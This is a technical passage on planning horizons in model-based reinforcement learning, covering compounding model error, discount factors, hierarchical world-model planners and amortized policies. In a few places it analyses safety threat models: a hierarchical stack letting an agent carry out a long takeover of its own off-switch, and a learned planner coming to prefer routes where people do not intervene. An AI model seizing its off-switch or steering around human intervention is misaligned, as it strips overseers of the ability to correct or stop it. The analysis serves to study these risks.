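A planner that simulates more steps takes more of a plan's consequences into account. The agent behind the wall set off for the gap once it planned seven steps ahead instead of six. With a perfect model and unlimited computation, an agent that planned over its whole task would do at least as well as one that stopped earlier. Real agents rely on learned models and have limited time, so planning further ahead also makes outcomes harder to predict and good plans harder to find.

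### How errors and options multiply

A learned world model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. Suppose the model adds a fresh error of 0.01 at every step. If old errors keep their size, the total after 20 steps is 0.2. If the environment increases them by 20% per step, as when a pole starts to topple, the total is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and 1.87 after 20. If the environment shrinks them by 20% per step, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds 0.05. How far ahead a model is useful therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

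Researchers have often kept simulations short to limit the error that the model accumulates. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Plan Value Estimation* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, MBPO, that starts with short simulations and gradually lengthens them during training. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around it. The agent learns to estimate that error from experience.

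A misread camera image can start the same process. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents in clean simulated scenes and then changed the backgrounds, lighting or camera position. TD-MPC2 had the lowest average score of nine agents on both sets of tasks. Training its model to make the same predictions from altered images as from clean ones raised its average from 599 to 778 on the first set and from 40 to 132 on the second, a set of robot manipulation tasks.

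An ablation on two of the manipulation tasks removed parts of the method one at a time. The agent kept only 46% of its performance without the part that aligns predictions over several steps, and 88% without the part that aligns just the initial latent states. This suggests that repeated prediction causes much of the performance loss. It can't be the only cause, though, because a model-free agent that makes no such predictions scored 626 and 41, only slightly better than the original TD-MPC2.

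The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps, about a million of ten steps and about 1.1 trillion of 20. Banerjee and colleagues describe the same growth in the computation needed by their robot planner, which takes over when a learned policy is about to enter a state from which it might not recover safely. They also prove that the reward lost through imperfect recoveries shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon lengthens, so a short plan is usually enough. Their proof assumes that the planner has an exact model of what each action will do, so it doesn't account for model error.

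Sampling-based planners can limit computation by drawing the same number of action sequences at every planning horizon. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the samples cover a smaller fraction of the possible plans as the horizon lengthens. With four actions available at each step, 768 different samples would cover 19% of all six-step plans and less than a billionth of all 20-step plans. The cross-entropy method searches more efficiently than one would expect from these figures, but it can still miss a good plan that resembles none of its early samples.

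### Planning with a model learned from limited data

An agent with an imperfect model can do better by discounting the future more steeply than its designers do. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using two discount factors. The evaluation factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ defines the agent's true performance, while the planner uses a guidance factor $\gamma$ that may be smaller. They call $\gamma$ the planning horizon, but it sets how much later rewards count, so lowering it shortens the objective horizon.

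The planner finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that would be best in its estimated model with discount factor $\gamma$. The *planning loss* is the most that this policy gives up, in any state, compared with the best possible policy:

$$\max_s \left( V^{*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \right).$$

Both values come from the real environment and use $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the planner knows the reward function, and it has estimated the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

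$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal with discount factor $\gamma$ for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term bounds what the agent loses by discounting the future too heavily. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the two discount horizons, $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the evaluation factor is 0.99, the guidance factor is 0.9 and the maximum reward is 1, the term is 100 − 10 = 90. It falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

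The second term is an upper bound on the loss from model errors, and it grows with $\gamma$ because more of the score depends on the model's estimates. Suppose the model overstates by 0.1 the chance that an action leads to a place where the agent earns 1 more per step. A planner with a ten-step discount horizon overvalues that action by about 1, and one with a 100-step horizon by about 10. Similar mistakes at later steps add to the total error.

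A higher discount factor also gives the planner more policies to choose from. At $\gamma = 0$, the only candidate is the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state, provided there are no ties. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma$ never removes a candidate. In an environment with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as long as the maximum reward isn't available in every state. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to pick one that scores well only because the model is wrong. This is the same problem as overfitting in statistics, where a complicated curve follows the noise in a few data points.

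The formula also shows how the best horizon changes with the amount of data. Write $h$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, $h_{\text{eval}}$ for $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ and $c$ for the square root, and set the maximum reward to 1. The limit on the loss becomes

$$h_{\text{eval}} - h + 2h^2c.$$

If we treat $c$ as independent of $h$, which is roughly right because $|\Pi_\gamma|$ appears only inside a logarithm, this is smallest at $h = 1/(4c)$. Since $c$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, quadrupling the data doubles the best horizon, up to a maximum of $h_{\text{eval}}$. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and a shorter objective has no advantage.

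The formula is a poor guide to the actual size of the loss. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95% confidence, the limit it gives can stay above 100, the most any policy could lose, until every action has been sampled about 2,700 times in every state. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured the loss directly in 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random actions each. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, a discount horizon of less than three steps.

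Such environments favour short horizons because each action leads to one of five states chosen at random, so the effects of a single choice soon fade. Building a tool, by contrast, has lasting effects. The rise in the best horizon is more likely to carry over to other tasks than the specific value of three steps.

A designer can't calculate the best discount factor directly, because that would require knowing the real environment's transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. The designer splits the data, plans with a model learned from one part, and tests the resulting policy in a model learned from the rest. In their experiments, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data.

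Data from other tasks can also lengthen the best planning horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks with only a few samples from each. The agent combines its estimate for the current task with an average over earlier ones. The more tasks it has seen and the more alike they are, the more accurate its model becomes and the further ahead it can usefully plan. Training a world model on a large collection of recordings should have a similar effect.

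### What a short objective costs when the model is accurate

A better model removes the benefit of a short objective but not the loss it causes. The first term in the formula overstates this loss for many tasks because it has to cover the worst case. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for task features that reduce the loss when the model is accurate. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) build on that work and also account for model error.

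In any environment with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. For the work-or-build agent with an endless future, this threshold is about 0.71. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore builds the tool, as it would at 0.99, and loses no long-run income. At 0.7, it never builds the tool and loses half of its possible long-run income.

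The possible loss below the Blackwell factor $\gamma_B$ depends on two quantities. The first, $\kappa$, is the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent follows the policy that is best for its own, shorter horizon. The second, $d$, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With an accurate model, the loss is at most

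$$\frac{d\,\kappa\,(\gamma_B - \gamma)}{(1-\gamma_B)\,(1-\gamma_B(1-d))}.$$

With $\gamma_B = 0.99$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 1$, the limit is $9\kappa$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ can be as large as 10, which gives the same limit of 90 as before. If the values of any two states differ by at most 1, the limit falls to 9. If actions don't affect the next state, the limit is zero.

Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose suggestions today don't affect the results of its suggestions tomorrow. Such a system can safely use a one-step objective. A company that wants an agent to build a customer base over several years would lose much more by using one, because the agent's early choices have lasting effects on value.

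Lefebvre and Durand also consider agents that observe only part of their situation and have to infer the rest from past observations. Their results suggest that short horizons may be especially useful for such agents, which include most robots and most software that deals with people.

### Changing only the planner's horizon

*HaM-World* tests how far ahead a planner should simulate. The researchers trained agents on four simulated control tasks for 100,000 steps with a planning horizon of six, then froze each agent's networks and changed only the number of steps the planner simulated. The table shows the results and how much the model's prediction error (the squared distance between predicted and actual latent states) grew between the third step and the twentieth.

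| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return | Return at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps, relative to 6 | Growth in prediction error, step 3 to step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 steps | 61.7 (+4.8%) | 4.6 times | 9 times |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 steps | 168.1 (−8.8%) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 steps | 36.0 (−85.8%) | 3.2 times | 16 times |
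| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 steps | 126.0 (−16.3%) | 3.3 times | 11 times |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task, and planning 20 steps ahead beat the original setting only on Cartpole. Longer plans gained 4.7 points on Cartpole and 11.8 on Cheetah, somewhat more than the standard deviations across the three training runs per task (3.8 and 8.4). On Finger, longer plans lowered the score by 218 points, against a standard deviation of 14. In Finger, a robotic finger has to keep a hinged object spinning, and a slight error in the finger's predicted position can decide whether it touches the object. This may be why long predictions fail so badly there.

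The two tasks whose errors grew fastest also lost the most reward, as expected if compounding errors caused the decline. However, the planner drew 128 candidate sequences in each of six rounds, and the researchers attribute the rise in planning time to keeping such a sample budget fixed. A 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a six-step plan, so the search was also less thorough with longer plans. Repeating the test with a perfect simulator would show how much of the decline came from the search alone.

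More training might also change the best horizon. Jiang and colleagues' reasoning implies that an agent with a more accurate model should benefit from longer plans, and 100,000 steps is little experience for these tasks. TD-MPC2's prediction error grew by only 10% to 15% between the third and twentieth steps, and by the twentieth it was lower than HaM-World's on all four tasks. The error levels aren't strictly comparable because the two models have different latent spaces, but the slower growth suggests that TD-MPC2 might tolerate longer plans. The researchers didn't test this, since they varied the horizon only for HaM-World's planner.

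Prediction errors hurt a planner's performance only if they change which plan it ranks highest. If two plans are worth 10 and 9, a planner whose estimates are each off by at most 0.4 still picks the better one, but with errors of up to 0.6 it may pick the worse one. In general, if each estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, the chosen plan is worth at most $2\epsilon$ less than the best one.

*HaM-World* tests how often the order changes by having both models score the same 64 action sequences in the same 600 situations. The HaM-World model ranked the best sequence first in 33% of cases, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2. Many of the sequences HaM-World ranked first in the other cases may have been nearly as good. Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors because they build up only within a single plan.

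Other results suggest that short simulations are often enough. Park and colleagues report that their model's predictions stayed consistent under visual changes with planning horizons of up to ten steps. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches soon stopped improving MuZero's play in Atari.

### What the terminal value does in these tests

HaM-World adds a learned terminal value to every plan, so its objective reaches about 100 steps ahead whether it simulates six steps or 20. If rewards are steady, six simulated steps contribute about 6% of a plan's score and 20 steps contribute about 18%. Changing the planning horizon mainly changes how much of the future the world model predicts and how much the critic estimates.

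The best planning horizon depends partly on whether the world model or the critic is more accurate, because longer plans reduce the effect of the critic's errors but increase the effect of the world model's. For example, if the critic misjudges the value of the final state by 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the plan's score shifts by 7.3 after three simulated steps but by only 1.2 after 20.

The Google DeepMind researchers who ran the camera experiment found a related trade-off. They added random noise to the approval their agent received based on how promising each step was. The noisier the approval, the more steps the agent had to optimize over to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

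The success of six-step planning therefore doesn't show that an agent could manage with a six-step objective. To test that, researchers would have to set the terminal value to zero, keep the same world model and vary the planning horizon again. *HaM-World* tests the effect of removing several other parts of its agent, but not the terminal value. On Reacher, where an arm earns reward only when its tip is on the target, the agent would probably do much worse without the terminal value, because all plans would score the same until the target came within six steps.

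The experiments by Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring how much a short objective reduces performance. In their random environments, a planner with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.3$ did relatively well with little data, but it fell well behind planners with higher discount factors once the agent had enough data for a good model.

The same study also tested a tree search on RockSample, in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The search used an accurate simulator and cut off every simulated trajectory at a set depth, apparently without adding an estimate of later reward, so the depth limited the objective as well as the simulation. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories, the rover earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Since the simulator was accurate, the limit on useful depth came from the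 search. All the depths tested were 20 steps or fewer, while a typical episode lasts hundreds of steps. A short objective can therefore be the best choice when computation is limited.

### When looking further ahead lowers the total

Even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search, performance need not rise steadily with the horizon. The same DeepMind researchers constructed a three-step task in which an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path and has no further choices. The upper path earns 91 in total and the lower path −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, but one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower. The following rewards produce this result:

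| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after one step | Total after two steps | Total after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent takes the upper path because it starts better, and by luck that path also ends better. The two-step agent correctly predicts the setback on the upper path but not the large reward that follows, so it takes the lower path. The three-step agent predicts both and takes the upper path. This irregularity can continue at much longer horizons. For example, Müller and Grüne's depot agent never leaves the depot if its horizon is an odd number of steps.

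An engineer who wants the best horizon has to test a range of values, because a bad result at one horizon doesn't rule out better results at longer ones. The engineer also can't infer an agent's horizon from its score. In this task, a score of 91 could come from an agent that considers every consequence or from one that considers only the first.

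## Hierarchical planning at several timescales

A planner that simulates every basic action soon runs into compounding prediction errors and too many possible plans. Hierarchical planners avoid much of this by working at several timescales. The top planner makes a coarse plan toward the goal, and each planner below works out how to carry out the first part of the plan above it. LeCun illustrated the idea with a trip from New York to Paris, in which a lower planner only has to get to the airport. Researchers have since built such planners on learned world models.

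### One planning cycle with two levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, a system with two world models. The lower model predicts the result of a basic action, and the upper model predicts the result of a *macro-action*, a single choice that stands for a sequence of basic actions. Both models use the same latent states, so the lower planner can aim for a state that the upper model predicted.

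For a robot arm that has to move a cup, one cycle goes like this:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state $z_1$ and the goal image into a latent state $z_g$.
2. The top planner searches for $H$ macro-actions $l_1, \dots, l_H$ that bring the predicted final state as close as possible to the goal.
3. The state that the upper model predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal, $\tilde{z}_1$. It might show the gripper closed around the cup.
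4. The lower planner searches for $h$ basic actions $a_1, \dots, a_h$ that bring its own predicted final state as close as possible to the subgoal.
5. The arm executes the first action or first few, the camera takes a new image, and both planners start again.

The two planners minimize costs of the same form:

$$E_{\text{top}} = \lVert z_g - F_2(l_1, \dots, l_H; z_1) \rVert_1, \qquad E_{\text{low}} = \lVert \tilde{z}_1 - F_1(a_1, \dots, a_h; z_1) \rVert_1.$$

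$F_2$ and $F_1$ give the final states that the upper and lower models predict, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two latent states. The final goal doesn't appear in the lower planner's cost.

The macro-actions are learned rather than written by hand. During training, a network called the action encoder reads the basic actions between two moments of a recording and compresses them into a few numbers (four for the robot arm). The upper model uses these numbers and the latent state at the first moment to predict the latent state at the second. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so the numbers come to encode the aspects of the movement that determine the resulting state.

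The compression makes the search much easier. When HWM strung the basic actions together without compressing them, its success rate on hard simulated mazes fell from 83% to 37%. For the arm, using more than about four numbers per macro-action was too little compression, and the top planner began to choose subgoals that the lower planner had trouble reaching.

The upper model also needs fewer predictions to look equally far ahead. It forecasts two seconds of arm movement in one prediction, while the lower model makes up to 16 in a row. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model beyond 1.5 seconds.

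### How far a stack reaches

The *stride* between two levels is the number of lower-level steps that one upper-level step covers. To find how far a level plans in basic steps, one multiplies its horizon by all the strides below it:

$$\text{reach of level } k = H_k \times s_2 \times s_3 \times \dots \times s_k.$$

If three levels each plan ten steps ahead, and a step at one level spans ten steps at the level below, they reach 10, 100 and 1,000 basic steps ahead. With seven such levels and a basic step of one second, the top planner would look about 116 days ahead, although each planner would simulate only ten steps.

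In practice, researchers have used shorter time steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested a stack of up to four levels in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot called an ant must walk to a given place. A first-level step covers five basic steps, and each further level doubles that number.

| Level | Stride-ten example: steps × length = reach | H-JEPA with three levels: steps × length = reach |
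|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 2 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| 3 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

The ant needs eight torques at every basic step, so a flat (single-level) planner that looked 115 basic steps ahead in the same maze had to choose 920 numbers. The three planners in the stack choose 20, 8 and 80 numbers, or only 108 in total.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reach of its hierarchical planner can grow exponentially with the number of levels while computation grows only linearly. The proof assumes a deterministic world, a perfect world model and an exact search. The planner chose three subgoals at each upper level, so each added level should ideally have tripled its reach. But in simulated manipulation tasks, the greatest distance at which it succeeded half the time grew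 about 1.9-fold per level, because longer attempts failed more often.

Long macro-actions have drawbacks too. An earlier system, described in *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lim and Lee, 2022), planned over learned skills of ten actions each. In a simulated kitchen, planning 20 skills ahead, or 200 of the episode's 280 steps, worked less well than planning a moderate number ahead. Lengthening each skill to 15 or 20 actions made little difference in the kitchen but made performance much worse in a maze, where the results of longer skills were harder to predict.

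### What HWM achieved

The HWM team tested their system on a Franka arm, a common research robot, using a single image of the finished task as the goal. HWM picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 70% of 50 trials, while the flat planner, which used the same kind of lower-level model, never succeeded. HWM also raised success from 0% to 60% with a box, and from about 30% to 70% on opening and closing drawers.

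The flat planner failed because the arm had to move away from the goal before approaching it. Only a plan's last state counts toward its score, so a plan that covered the whole task would still score well. But the flat planner looked only six steps ahead, so a plan that carried nothing to the destination could score better than one that went to fetch the cup. It did solve the two drawer tasks, out of seven, that needed only a straight push or pull.

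HWM's 70% success rate mostly reflects how many arrangements of cup and destination it could handle. The team tested ten arrangements five times each. HWM succeeded in 34 of 35 trials on seven of them, and in one of 15 on the other three.

In simulation, hierarchical planning helped more when the goal was farther away. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, hierarchy raised the success rate from 84% to 89% when start and goal were 25 steps apart, and from 17% to 61% when they were 75 steps apart. A flat model of about the same total size as the hierarchical one succeeded 15% of the time, so extra parameters don't explain the gain.

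On hard mazes with layouts absent from the training data, success rose from 44% to 83%. However, the same paper's comparison of model sizes lists 63% for an apparently identical flat planner, so the true gain on these mazes may be closer to 20 percentage points than to 39.

The best vision-language-action model compared with HWM, $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. HWM's world models had learned from about 77 times less data.

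The comparison is somewhat unfair because HWM received a goal image, while the $\pi$ models received a sentence. The researchers had to try several sentences. When told to put the cup on the shelf, the robot went for a shelf in the background, and when told to put it on the table, it set the cup down where it had found it. The researchers finally put a plate at the destination and told the robot to put the cup there. The $\pi$ models did have the advantage of an extra camera on the wrist. Octo, a policy that accepts goal images, never succeeded with the cup or the box, but one weak policy is little evidence about goal-image policies in general.

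### Separate latent spaces in H-JEPA

HWM uses one latent space for all levels, while H-JEPA, which some of the same researchers developed, gives each level its own. H-JEPA trains all its levels together, without rewards, and compares stacks of different depths with a flat planner.

| Environment | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (walking robot) | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
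| Four rooms (moving dot) | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube (picking and placing) | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

The upper levels discard details that change quickly and keep those that change slowly. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training small networks to recover facts from the latent states. In the ant maze, the robot's position was easy to recover at every level, but its pose was harder to recover at higher levels. In the four-room environment, the agent controlled one dot while a second dot wandered and jumped to a random place about every 35 steps. The upper levels kept the position of the agent's dot but little information about where the second dot was.

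This happens because training rewards each encoder for producing states that are easy to predict at that level's timescale. A leg's position 40 steps from now is harder to predict than the robot's rough location. The effect appeared in environments where the fastest parts of the scene changed at least three times as quickly as the slowest, but hardly at all in Push-T or Cube, where everything moves at a similar pace.

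Losing detail can help because the goal is a place, and the position of the ant's legs doesn't affect whether it has arrived. To measure this benefit alone, the researchers kept a flat search but computed its distance to the goal in an upper level's latent space. Success in the ant maze rose from 18% with the ordinary flat planner to at most 31%, so most of the rise to 73% required the full stack.

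The same loss of detail limits where a designer can put a guardrail. If the top-level state no longer contains the position of a person walking around the room, the top planner can't keep the agent away from that person. A lower level would have to do so, and its subgoal might already be on the other side of them.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the fourth level failed to help in the ant maze. With only three training runs per depth, the drop from 73% to 63% could be partly chance, but two features of the experiment probably contributed. The three-level planner could already plan 100 basic steps ahead, and the tasks took 82 on average. The four-level model also received less training, because it needed training clips of 121 basic steps instead of 61, and fewer clips of that length fit into the recordings.

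That shortage is much worse in Push-T, whose recorded episodes last only about 125 steps. The three-level model had 58% as many training clips as the flat one, and the four-level model had 14%. The researchers think this probably caused the collapse. Their own version of HWM, trained on the same clips with one latent space for all levels, also got worse on Push-T with three or more levels, which supports that explanation.

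### Which part has a short objective

The lowest-level planner in these systems has a short-horizon objective. In the ant maze, it usually scores a plan by its distance from a subgoal ten basic steps away, and the score includes nothing after that. An engineer who inspected only this planner might miss any planning the agent does beyond ten steps.

The agent's objective horizon is at least as long as the top planner's reach, because the subgoal comes from that planner's much longer plan. If the top planner predicts that a route will be blocked 90 steps from now, it can choose another, which changes the subgoal and therefore the torques the ant applies immediately. The subgoal has the same effect as the terminal value in TD-MPC2, since both let a short search serve a distant goal.

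This helps the agent stuck behind a wall, which needed a seven-step plan to set off for the gap. A top planner that can choose macro-actions of two or three steps finds the plan "up two, right three, down two", which ends at the target. The lower planner receives the square two steps up as its first subgoal, and each step in that direction lowers its cost. The agent gets through the gap even though the lower planner never looks more than three steps ahead.

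Hierarchy enables harmful detours in the same way. In the earlier example of an agent that could take over its own off-switch, a takeover that required 200 steps and doubled the agent's income raised its total income only if the objective covered more than 400 steps. A ten-step planner working alone would never attempt it. But in the three-level stack with stride ten, a top planner that maximized income over its reach of 1,000 steps would score the takeover higher than ordinary work, and the ten-step planner at the bottom would carry it out ten steps at a time.

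A designer can still keep a stack's objective short, but only by limiting how many basic steps ahead the top level plans. With a stride of ten and a limit of 100 basic steps, the third level could plan only one step, so there would be little reason to have it. The top level also could not use a terminal value.

HWM's experiments limited the top planner in another way on the longest Push-T tasks. The planner started with five top-level steps and dropped one each time the lower planner's horizon had passed, so every plan ended at about the same point in the episode. This gave planning a fixed deadline instead of a sliding window, which suits a benchmark whose episodes have a set length.

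### Subgoals from people and from machines

A person can also do the top planner's job. In the first pick-and-place tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues supplied the intermediate images, and the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

The HWM team later tested the same kind of planner with and without such help, using one image of the grasp for each arrangement.

| Planner | Source of the subgoal | Cup | Box |
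|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Flat | A person | 80% | 80% |
| HWM | Its own top planner | 70% | 60% |
| HWM | A person | 80% | 80% |

The flat planner's world model was evidently good enough for the task, and the planner lacked only an intermediate target, which HWM supplied almost as well as a person could. *RoboJEPA* (2026) likewise reports that a newer, separately developed world model completed real pick-and-place in 10% of trials when planning from a single goal image without subgoals.

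Automating subgoals means that nobody has to prepare images for every task, but it extends the robot's own objective over a much longer horizon. V-JEPA 2-AC, when given human subgoals, optimized one step at a time and could not select among overall strategies. HWM selects the overall strategy that its model predicts will end closest to the goal.

Those predictions can be wrong in ways that the search favours. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) added an upper level like HWM's to a small existing planner. On Push-T with the goal 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. Replacing the upper level's subgoals with true later states from the recordings raised it to 73.3%, so the lower planner could follow good subgoals.

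They found the fault by comparing the macro-actions from the recordings with those the search had chosen. With the chosen macro-actions, the model predicted a final state about 20 times closer to the real goal, in squared error, than with the recorded ones. But its prediction of the intermediate state, which served as the subgoal, was about four times further from what had really happened. The search had found macro-actions that seemed to reach the goal but passed through states of little use to the robot. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that an agent can't carry out "a model-induced fiction".

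Several remedies keep the subgoals closer to what the robot can do. Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to macro-actions resembling those in the training data and had the robot follow a single plan without replanning, which raised success to 64%. At 75 steps, following a single plan did worse than replanning. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) limits the number of steps between successive subgoals. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replace the top-level search with a small network trained on recorded movements to produce the subgoals. This improved on HWM's search by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four benchmarks and matched it on the fourth.

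He and colleagues changed the upper model to predict where the lower planner will actually end up when it pursues a given subgoal. The model learns this from thousands of practice attempts. On a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, their system succeeded in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for HWM and 12% for a flat planner. An ordinary upper world model with the same amount of practice succeeded in 27%. In one test on a real arm, the robot had to open a drawer with a cup in front of it. HWM pulled the drawer against the cup and succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, while the new system learned to move the cup first and succeeded in 12.

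This remedy creates a safety problem. Holtman's short-horizon agent leaves its own future choices out of its planning model, which helps keep its objective short. The upper model of He and colleagues is designed to predict what the rest of the agent will do, and it would also learn from human interventions. If people regularly stopped the arm when it reached across a certain area, subgoals there would fail in the practice data, and the top planner would come to prefer routes on which nobody stopped the arm.

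Even if every subgoal were reachable, the planner would choose them without the judgment a person brings. A person preparing an image of a grasp as a subgoal would avoid a route that carried a full cup over a laptop. HWM's top planner scores only the final state, so it would not penalize that route if it predicted no spill. Subgoals chosen by a person play much the same role as the overseer's approval in MONA. When the machine chooses them instead, the agent can follow a strategy that no person has considered.

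People could instead approve subgoals that the machine proposes. A separate network already turns HWM's latent subgoals into pictures, though only for display. A reviewer would have to work quickly, because on the Franka arm HWM chose a new subgoal at every step. The pictures might also omit details the reviewer needs, since in a stack like H-JEPA the states that cover the longest periods can contain the least detail.

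## Training a fast policy to imitate the planner

A planner repeats its search every time the agent has to act, and this search is often the slowest part of the system. LeWorldModel makes each prediction quickly, but its standard planner tries 300 plans in each of 30 rounds and simulates every plan for five steps. A single decision therefore takes 45,000 passes through the prediction network (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026, *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*).

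A slow plan can also be out of date by the time it is ready. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2 took about 27 milliseconds per step on a data-centre processor. At that speed, a robot that has to correct its balance every 10 milliseconds would be acting on plans for states it had already left.

Engineers often avoid the search by training a policy to reproduce the planner's choices. Researchers call this amortization because it spreads the computation used for planning over many later decisions. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to statistics, where the same method speeds up repeated inference.

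### The procedure and its uses

The basic method has three steps:

1. Run the planner in many situations and store each state with the action the planner chose.
2. Train a policy network to output the stored action when it receives the stored state.
3. Let the policy act, have the planner choose an action for each state the policy reaches, add these examples to the data and train again.

The third step is optional, but without it small mistakes can grow. Suppose a policy makes a mistake at 1% of steps, and each mistake leaves it permanently in states the planner never visited. Over 100 steps, it would spend about 37 of them off course on average, compared with about one if it could recover within a step. *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (2022) applies an interactive method of this kind to linear systems with constraints. The learned controller keeps the system stable,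 respects the constraints and performs as well as the planner, but these guarantees don't cover most robots because they aren't linear.

The trained policy can replace the planner or give the planner's search a good starting point, and LeCun proposes both uses. In the second, his agent would run the policy through the world model to draft a complete plan, which the planner would then improve. A policy can also act alone in familiar states and leave unfamiliar ones to the planner.

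Recent systems for latent world models save planning time by starting from good candidate plans. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) generates a plan aimed at the goal and searches from there. It succeeded in 96.5% of trials on average across four simulated tasks, with about 11 milliseconds of planning per decision. *LeFlow* (2026) replaces the repeated search with a network that proposes several paths to the goal, then simulates each one in the world model and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. This cut planning time roughly tenfold, and the final check was essential for getting plans the robot could carry out.

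### What the policy inherits

A network trained to copy the three-step planner in the work-or-build example learns only to work, because that planner never builds. Events after the third step have no effect on the training examples, so pure imitation preserves the short horizon.

However, the agent no longer contains the limit itself. Like the table that the model-free cart learned, the copy has no horizon or reward for an engineer to read or change. Amos calls such a policy *fully amortized*, meaning that it produces an answer without using the objective. LeFlow is *semi-amortized* because it still scores its candidates before acting, so an engineer can change its choices immediately by changing the score.

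The examples also don't determine what the policy will do in unfamiliar states. Suppose a new kit lets the agent build its tool in one step instead of two. The planner would build immediately, because building would earn 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 3 for working. The policy was trained only on examples of working. It might keep working or do something that suits neither objective, depending on how the network generalizes.

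Some policies take the goal as an input, which restores part of the planner's flexibility. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network that receives the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. It matched or beat LeWorldModel's planner in seven of eight comparisons, using less than a hundredth of the computation per decision. In the larger of two tests on moving a cube, it succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 67% for the planner.

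This network, however, learned from the recorded demonstrations that had also trained the world model, rather than from the planner. Its training goals were states up to 50 actions later, while the planner looked 25 actions ahead, so replacing the planner doubled the maximum distance at which a goal could affect an action. Giving the network a smaller number of remaining steps wouldn't reliably undo this, because the demonstrator may have chosen an action for a purpose beyond the state that training used as its goal.

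Policies of this kind are arguably safer than planners. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, Beren Millidge expects their behaviour in new situations to stay close to their behaviour in training, and to become more predictable as networks and datasets grow. One commenter replied that nobody can list all the new situations an agent might meet, so it is hard to say how quickly the errors would shrink. Others argued that a network without an explicit planner might still search internally.

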